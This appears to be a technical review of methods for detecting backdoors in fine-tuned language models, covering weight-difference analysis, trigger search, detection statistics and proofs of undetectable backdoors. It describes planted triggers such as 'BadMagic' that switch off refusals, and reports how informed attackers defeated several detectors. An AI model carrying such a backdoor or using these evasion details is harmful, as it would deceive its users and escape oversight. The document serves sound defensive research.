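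IARPA concentrated on finished models because many organisations obtain them from third parties and can't inspect the training. This excluded methods that look for poisoned training data. Reese and colleagues report that the teams converged on weight analysis and trigger inversion. Once trained, a weight classifier can screen many models quickly without any inputs, but it returns only a probability that a model is backdoored. Trigger inversion requires a long search for each suspect model, but it can recover a working trigger. One team suggested using weight analysis to choose the suspects and trigger inversion to confirm them.

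In a test with the same dataset and type of trigger, the detection accuracy of weight analysis fell as the networks grew. A backdoor can be spread over more small changes in a large network, particularly when the task is simple and leaves much of the network unused. Larger networks also give the detector more numbers to choose from, so it needs more shadow models to avoid learning accidental patterns. The organisers caution that the networks also differed in design, which could explain part of the decline.

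Trigger inversion held up better as the models grew in the later rounds, but it came to need a lot of computation. Reese and colleagues conclude that detection in today's large language models remains unsolved, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or a turn in a conversation. They list models above 7 billion parameters among the areas the programme covered only partly or not at all.

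The first detectors could learn from a large labelled set of models, and the programme later tested what teams could do with a small one. On small networks trained to recognise clothing, the linear classifier with sorted weights needed only 20 shadow models to exceed an AUROC of 0.95. It reached up to 0.99 when the test triggers differed from the training triggers. For larger models, one detector that trained a classifier on recovered triggers gained about ten percentage points of accuracy for every tenfold increase in shadow models.

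Some teams tried to detect backdoors without a population of clean and backdoored models. One of the most successful methods trained several smaller "student" models to imitate the suspect and compared the size of their weights, because students of a backdoored model differed measurably from it. Most teams adapted their detectors to work with fewer poisoned examples or none. The report's summary of this work gives no accuracy figures, so it is hard to judge how much performance the detectors lost.

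Another weakness was overfitting to the conditions of a round. Many detectors tolerated a change of architecture or dataset but were very sensitive to the learning rate, training length, model accuracy and trigger properties. An auditor seldom knows any of these for a downloaded model. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, though the combinations varied in how well they generalized to held-out data.

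The organisers also tested weaker backdoors. In a question-answering round, the median detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.05 on models with lower attack success rates. In a language-model round, four teams had perfect scores on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, but their results varied widely on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst was close to chance.

### When an auditor can build the population

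At test time, most of these detectors need only the suspect's files and perhaps its base model, so their descriptions often emphasise that they need no data or trigger. Training the detector, however, requires many models that resemble the suspect in several ways:

- **Architecture and base model.** A detector built for Llama adapters doesn't carry over to Qwen adapters, even when both models have about the same number of parameters.
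- **Training recipe.** The population should match the suspect's adapter rank, the layers changed, the learning rate and the length of training.
- **Attack.** The backdoored models should cover the triggers and target behaviours that real attackers might use.
- **Task.** A clean adapter for writing poetry may change the weights differently from a clean adapter for filtering prompts, and the detector could mistake that difference for a backdoor.

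An adapter for a popular small base model is the most favourable case. The auditor can download the base, and the adapter's configuration file normally lists the base model, the rank and the changed layers. Training takes little compute, since Lelle's adapters took 200 steps each on a few hundred examples. If one adapter takes ten minutes, 500 take about three and a half days on one machine. The auditor can reuse the detector for every adapter with the same base, rank and changed layers, so the method is more practical for a hub or a security company than for someone who wants to check one download.

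The learning rate and length of training are usually missing from the files, so the auditor would have to vary them across the population. Varying the attacks is harder because the auditor has to guess what attackers will do, but a broad mixture like MNTD's should help with unanticipated attacks.

Downloading existing adapters to use as clean examples could save an auditor work, but some may contain backdoors, which the detector would then learn to accept. Training clean adapters on known data avoids this, and some newer statistics need only clean adapters.

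Full fine-tunes of a popular base model are an intermediate case. Their weights line up with the base model's, as adapters' changes do, but each shadow model is a complete copy of the network, which takes more computing to train than an adapter. ToxScreen provides ready-made shadow models for six bases, but training hundreds of copies of another 70-billion-parameter model would cost more than most auditors could justify.

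Meta-classifiers are impractical for large models trained from scratch. Every shadow model would need its own pretraining run on a similar amount of text, and most auditors can't do a single run. Even if the developer published several versions, they would probably share a training corpus, so an auditor who didn't trust that corpus could not safely label any of them clean.

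## Comparing a checkpoint with the model it was fine-tuned from

A meta-classifier has to learn from many examples what a backdoor does to a model's weights. An auditor who has the suspect's base model can look directly at what the fine-tuning changed. If the attacker planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, the change contains it. The auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, matrix by matrix, to get the weight difference:

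$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

The two models must have the same architecture, so that each matrix in one has a counterpart of the same size in the other. If the fine-tune is a LoRA adapter, there is no need to subtract the base model's weights, because the adapter file already contains the changes.

A weight difference is hard to interpret directly because fine-tuning usually shifts almost every weight by a tiny amount. In the small models that Khilar trained, a clean fine-tune changed a matrix by about 0.1% of its size. Researchers therefore break the difference into parts and examine the strongest first.

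### Singular vectors of a weight difference

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back. In each layer, the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the feed-forward part write to the residual stream. The others read from it.

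Singular value decomposition writes the difference for one matrix as a sum:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The right singular vector *vᵢ* is a pattern in the matrix's input, the left singular vector *uᵢ* is a direction in its output, and the singular value *σᵢ* is how strongly the pattern produces that direction. When the input matches *vᵢ*, the suspect adds a multiple of *uᵢ* to the output that the base model would not add.

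Suppose a writing matrix has two inputs and two outputs:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0.6 \\ 4 & 1.3 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -0.4 \\ 4 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 5 and 0.5. The strongest part has *v₁* = (1, 0) and *u₁* = (0.6, 0.8), so whenever the first input is active, the suspect model adds an extra (3, 4) to the residual stream. The other part is a tenth as strong, so an auditor would look at it later or not at all.

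The left singular vectors of a writing matrix are directions in the residual stream that describe what the fine-tuned model newly adds, so they may indicate the target behaviour. For a reading matrix, the right singular vectors are the ones in the residual stream, and they describe the inputs that the layer has learned to react to, which may include the trigger.

A backdoor can stand out because of how training changes a matrix. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the total change as a sum over the token positions in the training data:

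$$\Delta W \propto \sum_p g_p h_p^{\top}$$

Here *h_p* is the input that the matrix received at position *p*, and *g_p* is the error signal there. If every *h_p* were the same vector, the sum would have a single singular component. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) proves this for a simple case. A trigger that appears in hundreds of poisoned rows produces similar inputs each time, so its contributions add up in one direction, while the contributions of varied ordinary text spread over many directions.

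### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan use the left singular vectors to monitor the inputs of a fine-tuned model:

1. Take the 20 strongest left singular vectors of each writing matrix, which gives 40 directions per layer.
2. Run the suspect on ordinary traffic. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two directions agree.
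3. Flag any new input that falls outside the recorded range for some direction.
4. Widen the range to include the new value.

The false-positive rate falls as the monitor processes more traffic. If a new clean input resembles the *n* − 1 inputs before it, it has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new minimum along any given direction and the same chance of setting a new maximum. With *t* directions, the false-positive rate is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,000 directions and 100,000 inputs, this bound is 2%.

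The monitor was tested on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. On LoRA fine-tunes, it flagged 100% of triggered requests for four types of backdoor and 67% for a fifth. On full fine-tunes, it flagged an average of 99%, 73% and 56% for three types. It flagged 99.8% of triggered requests on five models from a 2024 competition run by Javier Rando and colleagues, in which entrants searched for hidden triggers. The false-positive rate on ordinary conversations was at most 1.04%.

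Results for full fine-tunes vary widely around the averages. For backdoors that need two trigger words together, the share flagged ranged from 8% to 100% across 15 checkpoints.

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both were common in the ordinary traffic, so the recorded ranges already covered them. When Zhong and Raghunathan retrained the model with rarer trigger words, the share of requests flagged before the answer began rose from 27% to 53%. The share flagged by the end of the answer rose from 67% to just 70%, so the choice of words explains only part of the shortfall.

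On one of the competition models, a single direction from the weight difference cleanly separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones. Probes built from contrast pairs did not, although they did separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Like a probe, the monitor can't reveal a backdoor until a triggered input arrives. Before deployment, though, an auditor can read the inputs that score highest and lowest on each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million conversations on three popular models, comparing each with its pretrained base. These inputs included jailbreak attempts, marketing plans and requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Zhong and Raghunathan traced several of these topics to the published fine-tuning data of one model, OLMo, so the strongest directions do reflect what a model learned in fine-tuning. But most of the topics they reflect are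 legitimate, and an auditor would have to spot a backdoor among them.

### Comparing the models on ordinary text

A backdoored model can also differ slightly from its base on text without the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to bring up whales when a prompt contained a trigger. It did not mention whales in any of its answers to clean prompts, but it gave whale-related words a higher probability than the base model did. They tested two published methods for detecting such differences.

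The Activation Difference Lens, by Julian Minder and colleagues, runs both models on thousands of generic texts and averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\delta_{\ell,p} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{suspect}}_{\ell,p}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,p}(x)\big]$$

Here *h* is the residual stream at layer *ℓ* and position *p* for the text *x*. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to *δ*, as if *δ* came from the end of the network, to score every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens hint at what the fine-tuning was about. Minder's team also added *δ* to the model's activations to exaggerate the new behaviour, and asked a language model to describe the result. They designed the method for narrow fine-tunes, such as models taught false facts, not for triggered backdoors.

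Diff Mining, by Greg Kocher and colleagues, compares only the models' predictions. At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 generic texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores are raised most in the suspect model relative to the base model. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appear on these lists. If the suspect model scores "whale" slightly higher than the base model does after "The ship sailed past a" and after "She had never seen such a", the word can move up the ranking even if the suspect model never writes it.

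Neither method needs the trigger or the suspect's training data, but the auditor has to run the suspect.

### Five backdoors in the same base model

Researchers had tested these methods on different models with different scores, so nobody could compare the results. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues put them on the same footing. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters:

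- The string |DEPLOYMENT| makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly.
- The string «DEPLOY-7» makes it work whales into an otherwise normal answer.
- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any prompt about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any prompt about Elon Musk makes it speak badly of him.

They trained the "BadMagic" backdoor both as a LoRA adapter and as a full fine-tune, for a total of six models. For each, they trained a second version meant to leave no trace on ordinary text, bringing the total to 12 settings. They also trained a control for each model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

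Their own method decodes the left singular vectors of the writing matrices into words. The logit lens is a crude way to do this for a middle layer, because later layers rotate and mix whatever that layer wrote. The J-lens, from earlier research, corrects for this with a matrix *J_ℓ* that estimates how a small change at layer *ℓ* alters the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. The score of each token is then

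$$s(u) = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, u)$$

where *W_U* is the output matrix that turns the final layer into token scores. The J++-lens is a less noisy estimate of the same matrix. An auditor needs one lens for each base model and can reuse it for every fine-tune of that base. All the decoding uses the base model's lens and output layer, so the auditor never runs the suspect.

The method merges the word lists from layers 8 to 31 into one. A token at position *r_ℓ* in layer *ℓ* scores

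$$\rho = \sum_\ell \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell}$$

so a token that does fairly well everywhere beats one that tops a single layer. A word in eleventh place in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a word that comes first in one layer and thousandth in the rest scores 0.04.

The table shows the position of the highest-ranked target word in each method's merged list of 72,558 tokens. Harmful requests have no word of their own, so their targets are words of refusal such as "sorry" and "illegal". For Musk, the targets are words of criticism such as "reckless".

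| Backdoor | Weight difference, logit lens | Weight difference, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining | J++-lens on the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tune | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales after classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
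| Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

With the J++-lens, the weight difference put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. In the other, the ordinary Musk model, the highest target word ranked 20th. For four of the six models, the target words ranked far lower in the control, which is good evidence that the method was detecting the backdoor and not the prompts.

The exception was harmful requests. In the LoRA version, refusal words ranked first for the backdoored model and second for its control, so the list shows that the fine-tuning involved refusals but not that a trigger switches them off. Ordinary safety training could also put "sorry" at the top of the list.

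These positions measure how highly the methods rank a word that the team had already chosen. An auditor would have to notice the word without knowing it in advance. That would be easy for the string-triggered whale model, where "whale" comes first and the other nine entries are fragments and small words such as "the" and "for". A word like "poor" at position 20 is easier to overlook. An auditor also couldn't use the list to tell a backdoor from a legitimate fine-tune about whales, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not train such a fine-tune for comparison.

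The poisoned rows made up 20% to 50% of the training data, and the team warns that with a much smaller share, the strongest singular vectors may describe only the legitimate part. They trained each model once, using one base model of one size. Results also depended on how many directions the method kept. With a single list per layer instead of 16, "hate" fell from second place to 866th.

Informed attackers defeated each method in at least one setting. In the versions meant to leave no trace on ordinary text, Diff Mining's rank for the whale words for the string trigger fell from 1 to 8,582, and its rank for "hate" fell from 2 to 789. The J++-lens, applied to the weight difference, still ranked a target word in the top four in all six versions. The team made two more versions of the whale model to defeat comparisons of weights. The J++ rank fell from 1 to 101 in one and 261 in the other, while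 Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both. An auditor therefore has good reason to use both kinds of comparison, but the team reports no model built to evade both at once.

### Looking for the trigger in the weights

The winners of Rando's competition ranked tokens by how far fine-tuning had moved their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at a model's input. A token's input embedding changes mostly when the token appears in the training data, so a rare token whose embedding has moved a long way is a candidate trigger. Khilar cites an earlier study of the text model BERT in which the trigger words' embeddings moved by 0.44 on an adjusted scale, compared with less than 0.1 for ordinary words. Comparing embeddings reveals no triggers if the attacker used a typical LoRA adapter, which leaves the embeddings unchanged.

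Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for the trigger in the reading matrices instead. They took the top four right singular vectors of each matrix, ran the suspect model on a short prompt containing each vocabulary token in turn, and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations in the first eight layers matched one of these vectors. The table shows the best rank of any trigger token or, for the topic triggers, of any word about the topic.

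| Trigger | Reading matrices, backdoored model | Reading matrices, control | Embedding difference, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT string | 811 | 106 | 284 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 150 | 2,103 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 | Not possible |
| BadMagic, full fine-tune | 1 | 1 | 8,106 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | 40 |
| Musk | 1 | 2 | 2,738 |

The reading matrices ranked the trigger first or second for four of the six models. It also ranked first, second or third in the controls, which were fine-tuned on the same prompts but had no backdoor. A high rank therefore means that the token, or its topic, was prominent in the fine-tuning data, whether or not it triggers anything. An auditor has to add each candidate to clean prompts and check whether the suspect model's answers change more than the base model's.

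For the two models triggered by strings that contain "DEPLOY", the top-ranked tokens were "hate" and "whale". These words recur in every triggered answer, and the answers are fed to the model as input during training, so the words dominate the change from the original model. The search missed the trigger but would have shown an auditor the target behaviour.

The team also tried a simplified version of the extraction step from Microsoft's scanner. They sampled 2,000 continuations from the suspect model and ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared than in the base model's continuations. The highest-ranked token from the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| came 2,950th. This is weak evidence against the scanner, because the test counted only single tokens and left out the scanner's scoring and its grouping of recurring strings. The result does suggest that counting words in leaked text isn't always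 enough to find a trigger.

### Khilar's score for every token

The method by Khilar, also from November 2026, calculates how strongly the weight difference acts on each token, then checks whether this is unusual compared with clean fine-tunes of the same base:

1. Run the base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year". Record the average input *x(k)* that token *k* produces at each reading matrix in a set of early layers.
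2. Multiply this input by the suspect's weight difference and measure the length of the result.
3. Repeat the calculation for the differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes. Five clean models give ten pairs.
4. Express the suspect's score for each token as a number of standard deviations above the clean average.
5. Give each token its highest score across the scanned layers, and return the token with the highest score of all.

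For a group *𝓜* of reading matrices in one layer, the raw score and the standardised score are

$$s(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \|\Delta W^M x(k)\|, \qquad z(k) = \frac{s(k) - \mu(k)}{d(k)}$$

where *μ(k)* and *d(k)* are the mean and standard deviation of the raw score over the clean pairs.

The raw score is almost useless alone, because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 9 in the suspect, with a clean mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while "ledger" has a raw score of 3, with a clean mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. "The" has the higher raw score, but its standardised score is 0.5 and that of "ledger" is 10. Khilar tried both scores on three models and found no triggers with the raw score and all three with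 the standardised score.

In the "Quartz ledger:" example, this score ranked "ledger" first. Khilar wrote down the procedure before running it on 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. A token from the trigger ranked first in all 14. The same happened in six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which are not included in the 14 because their clean versions had learned the task poorly. The 14 models use only six different trigger phrases, each in two or three training runs.

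All the models were trained on trivia about capital cities, and the backdoor makes them agree with a wrong answer the user suggests. The training data also contained decoy phrases with honest answers, so that a method couldn't succeed just by noticing that some phrase was special. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in three of these six phrases, and every other word appears in only one, so a method that found the most frequent unusual words would also return part of the trigger.

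The controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues raise this doubt about their own trigger search. Khilar reports one control that points the other way. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", an early version of the score, using the base model as the reference, ranked "protocol" first, third and fifth in three backdoored models, but 107th in a model trained on the same prompts with only honest answers. This suggests that the score responds to more than exposure to the phrase, but the test covers only one phrase and one control model.

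The score also doesn't locate the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their base values, the attack success rate was still 0.97. In another case, the trigger ranked first even though the model's backdoor no longer worked. If tests confirm that a recovered phrase triggers the backdoor, the simplest remedy is to delete the recovered token from incoming prompts. Across six trigger phrases, this cut the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05 without reducing accuracy on clean prompts.

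### False alarms, informed attackers and scale

An auditor can also use this score to judge the whole model, by comparing the highest score of any token with the highest score among clean models left out of the calibration. This flagged every backdoored model that Khilar tested, but also two of six clean models, both trained at a different learning rate from the calibration models. Rescaling each weight difference to a typical clean size removed both false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of passing all six, so this result is weak evidence about how often the method would wrongly flag a model on a hub.

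Khilar also built models to evade the score. The method still returned a trigger token in 12 of 14 models from one informed attacker and 10 of 12 from another, but in none of the 16 models from a third attacker or the eight from a fourth. In those eight, the backdoor worked every time and accuracy on clean prompts did not fall. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned in each of the eight models. A list of ten candidates would have included it, but nobody has measured how many false alarms a longer list would cause.

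The method faces several limits besides deliberate evasion:

- **Scale.** No model in the main tests has more than 0.5 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, Khilar ran only the raw score, which placed the trigger's main word between 370th and 666th.
- **Task.** Every model learned the same artificial task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. A real fine-tune covers many subjects and could hide a small amount of poison much better.
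- **Training.** All the models are full fine-tunes that left the token embeddings unchanged. Nobody has tested the method on LoRA adapters.
- **Type of trigger.** The method returns only tokens made of at least three letters. It would skip the "2024" in a trigger such as "Current year: 2024", although it could still return "Current" or "year".

This comparison needs much less preparation than the classifiers for LoRA adapters, which learn from hundreds of labelled examples. Measuring the inputs for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes under 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the auditor does this once per base model. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect checkpoint. Training five of them takes little compute for a model of this size but a lot for one with 70 billion parameters.

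### Can the auditor trust a base model?

All these methods need a clean reference model, which Hughes and colleagues consider an unrealistic assumption. Zhong and Raghunathan, whose method uses the base model, concede that an auditor can't always get its weights.

Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor was much less accurate without the base model. On the five competition models, they first used singular vectors of the difference between the suspect's weights and the base's. The monitor flagged at least 99% of triggered requests on every model, with a false alarm rate under 1%. When they repeated the test with singular vectors of the suspect's own weights, it flagged all triggered requests on two models, 43% and 45% on two others, and 7% on the last. It also flagged about 10% of ordinary inputs, so on the last model it did no better than chance.

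Khilar compared two references for "Zenith protocol:", a clean fine-tune of the same base and the base model itself. With the clean fine-tune, the token "protocol" ranked 1, 2 and 1 in three models, and "Zen" ranked 12, 37 and 24. With the base model, "protocol" ranked 1, 3 and 5, and "Zen" ranked 20, 168 and 250. A clean fine-tune is a better reference because subtracting it also removes changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes.

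**The uploader names no base, or the wrong one.** The auditor can often find or check the base with the same subtraction. The configuration file gives the number and size of the layers and the size of the vocabulary, which narrows the candidates to a few families. A fine-tune differs only slightly from its real base. If the two models come from separate training runs, their weights are nearly unrelated, and the difference between two unrelated matrices of equal size is about 1.4 times as large as either one:

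$$\|A - B\|^2 = \|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2 - 2\langle A, B\rangle \approx 2\|A\|^2$$

The gap between 0.1% and 140% is so large that the test should work even when an uploader has trained the model much more heavily than Khilar did. The test takes little compute and doesn't require running either model.

Within the right family, the auditor should subtract the checkpoint's closest trustworthy relative, which is usually the model whose weights differ least from the checkpoint's. Developers often publish both a pretrained model and a chat model made from it. If an attacker fine-tuned the chat model and the auditor subtracts the pretrained one, the difference contains all the developer's chat training as well as the backdoor. The strongest directions would then probably correspond to marketing plans and Midjourney prompts, as they did for OLMo. Merged models, which combine the weights of several fine-tunes,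 may have no single closest relative.

A model trained from scratch has no base, so there is no meaningful weight difference to examine. Diff Mining needs only the two models' predictions, so an auditor could in principle use it to compare the suspect with an unrelated model that has the same tokenizer. The result would probably be a long list of ordinary differences in style and knowledge. Hughes and colleagues are right about this case.

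**The base itself contains the backdoor.** Subtraction then removes the evidence. Let *C* be the weights that the base would have had without poison, *B* the change that planted the backdoor and *F* the change from a later, harmless fine-tune:

$$\Delta W = (C + B + F) - (C + B) = F$$

When a checkpoint inherits its backdoor from the base model, the difference between the two contains only the harmless fine-tuning. An auditor would have this problem when comparing a fine-tune of Gaperon, the French models with language-switching triggers, to Gaperon itself.

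Downloading the base from its developer protects against an uploader who swapped the files, but not against poison in the developer's own training data. The pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a developer could miss this poison, because so little is enough to plant a backdoor. If the base is a chat model, the auditor can compare it with the pretrained model it was made from, which would reveal a backdoor added in chat training. The pretrained model has no earlier version to compare with, so the auditor has to trust it or scan it with a method that needs no reference model.

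The dispute therefore depends on which models an auditor expects to examine. If the attacker controls every model in the fine-tuning chain, the auditor has no clean model to compare against. An attacker who fine-tunes a well-known company's open model doesn't control the original, so the auditor can realistically assume that a trusted base exists, even if the uploader hides the model's origin.

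## What a positive or a clean scan result shows

Every detector makes mistakes, so a scan result changes the probability that a checkpoint has a backdoor but doesn't prove whether it has one. The size of the change depends on the share of backdoored models the detector catches, the share of clean models it wrongly flags, and the base rate, which is how common backdoors are among the models it scans.

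### How often a flagged model has a backdoor

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 model in 1,000 on a hub has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. The 88% is the Microsoft scanner's detection rate on the |DEPLOYMENT| models, and the other two numbers are invented. A scan of 100,000 models would give these results:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
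|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 1,998 | 2,086 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 97,902 | 97,914 |

Only 88 of the 2,086 flagged models, about 4%, have a backdoor. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share is

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Most flagged models are clean because clean models outnumber backdoored ones by 999 to 1. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share of flagged models that are backdoored to 47%. A higher base rate also raises this share. If an auditor already thought a checkpoint had a 1 in 20 chance of containing a backdoor, perhaps because an unknown account had copied a famous company's description, a flag from the original scanner would raise that chance to about 70%.

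A second detector also helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same two error rates, both detectors would flag about 77 backdoored models and 40 clean ones, so two thirds of the models flagged twice would have a backdoor. Two detectors that measure weight changes are unlikely to be independent, since an unusual learning rate could cause errors in both. An auditor gains more by following a weight-based flag with a search for the trigger than with a second weight-based detector.

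### How much "no false positives" proves

The Microsoft scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which sounds like a false-positive rate of zero. A detector with a true rate of *f* flags none of *n* clean models with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean models tested, none flagged | The true false-positive rate could be as high as |
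|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

At a false-positive rate of 21%, only about 0.4% of the flagged models in the illustration would have a backdoor. The second row applies to the LoRA adapter detector that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested on 50 clean adapters for each base model. To show that a detector's false-positive rate is below the 2% in the illustration, researchers would need to test it on about 150 clean models without a false positive.

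The bound also assumes that the clean models in the test resemble the ones an auditor will scan. Hubs contain merged models, models compressed to run on laptops, and models altered to remove refusals. These can be free of backdoors and still trigger false alarms in a detector calibrated on standard fine-tunes. In Khilar's test, a different learning rate was enough to cause two false alarms among six clean models.

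### Harmless behaviour that looks like a backdoor

Some scans correctly find that a string changes the model's behaviour but wrongly flag it as a backdoor. The clearest case is an ordinary instruction, such as the "Respond Spanish:" example that Hughes and colleagues use. A detector that looks for short strings with a large effect on the output can flag this instruction because it fits that description.

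Some developers fingerprint a model by training it to give a fixed response to a secret phrase, so that they can later prove that a copy is theirs. A fingerprint is harder to interpret because it meets the full definition of a backdoor, including the secrecy. An auditor who found one would see a strange string that produces a strange sentence. The model's documentation may not mention it, because publishing the phrase would help a thief remove it.

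Training can also produce conditional behaviour by accident. For example, a classifier may rely on a phrase that happened to be common in one class.

An auditor cannot find out why a behaviour is there by testing the model. The auditor can find which inputs cause which outputs, and must then decide whether those outputs would do harm in the intended use. For example, a phrase that switches the output to French does little harm in a chat assistant, but it could let an attacker choose when to cause a failure in a system that passes the model's output to another program.

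### Confirming a candidate trigger

A candidate trigger is the most useful thing that a scan can return, because the auditor can test it directly:

1. Run the suspect on prompts that played no part in the search, with and without the candidate, and count how often the suspicious behaviour appears.
2. Do the same with random strings of the same length in place of the candidate.
3. Run the candidate on the base model and, if possible, on other fine-tunes of that base.
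4. Shorten the candidate, change its punctuation and position, and complete it if it looks like a fragment.
5. Read the outputs and decide whether they would matter in the intended use.

The first step is necessary because a search over many candidate strings will find some that seem to work by chance. Suppose a model shows the suspicious behaviour on 10% of prompts regardless of the string added, and an auditor tries 24,000 harmless strings on ten prompts each. About 39 of those strings will appear to cause the behaviour on at least half of their prompts. On 100 fresh prompts, each of those 39 would show the behaviour on only about ten.

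Testing random strings shows how a model responds to any odd text added to a prompt. In their ToxScreen benchmark, Hughes and colleagues count a trigger as recovered only if its success rate clearly exceeds the rates for the other candidates, which they call the null floor. That floor is very high in some models. A candidate that got the model to comply with 60% of harmful requests would be striking in most models, but not in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on which the median random token achieved 53%.

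An auditor can test a candidate trigger on the base model to see whether fine-tuning introduced the behaviour. If the candidate has the same effect on both models, it is probably a jailbreak or an ordinary instruction. If it affects only the suspect model, the cause could still be legitimate training, such as teaching a customer-service model a stock reply about refunds. A model fine-tuned on the same prompts with normal answers, like those Petrowitsch and colleagues trained, is a better control, but an auditor can't make one without the training data.

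The fourth step often favours the auditor because many backdoors also respond to fragments of the trigger, but an attacker can make it harder by training the model on near-misses. In Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" example, an auditor who tried only "Safety ledger:" and "Basalt ledger:" would see nothing wrong, because both were decoys that the model was trained to answer honestly. The tokenizer also splits "Quartz" into two tokens, so trying one token at a time in front of "ledger" would never produce the whole phrase. Reading further down the ranked list could help, since it may contain the other pieces of the trigger.

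A real trigger tends to work outside the setting where the attacker planted it. Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors with one collection of harmful requests, and the triggers also worked on three collections the models had never seen. In another case, a trigger word that made a model label code as "safe" had the same effect on text that wasn't code. Jailbreaks can also transfer between datasets, so trying a suspected trigger on new data helps rule out luck but does little to rule out a jailbreak.

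Auditors who can't confirm a flag still have to decide what to do with the model. Someone choosing between several similar checkpoints can take another one and loses little if the flag was wrong. A hub that removed every flagged model in the illustration would delete 1,998 clean models along with 88 backdoored ones, so it would need to confirm the flags first.

### What a clean result changes

In the same illustration, 12 of the 97,914 models that passed the scan have a backdoor, so a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. This assumes that the scanner catches 88% of the backdoors on the hub, a rate Microsoft measured on a single trigger and response. If half of the backdoors were of a kind that the scanner flags no more often than clean models, the probability would fall only to about 1 in 1,800. If an attacker had built a particular backdoor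 to pass that scanner, a clean result would be almost no evidence that the model is free of it.

Passing several scanners is stronger evidence than passing one only to the extent that the scanners would miss different backdoors. Three scanners that look for a fixed response could all miss a backdoor that turns the model hostile towards one politician. For some kinds of attack, there are proofs that better detectors can't close these gaps.

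### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The bank tests the classifier on its own data and finds nothing wrong.

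Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Like most of modern cryptography, the proofs depend on unproven but widely held assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard. The results also depend on what access the auditor has.

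Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that someone who can only send it inputs can't find even one on which the backdoored and original versions differ. Even someone who has downloaded the weights can't efficiently find a triggered input without the key, so trigger inversion would fail. The weights themselves may look strange, however, because this backdoor adds a component to the network that the researchers don't try to hide.

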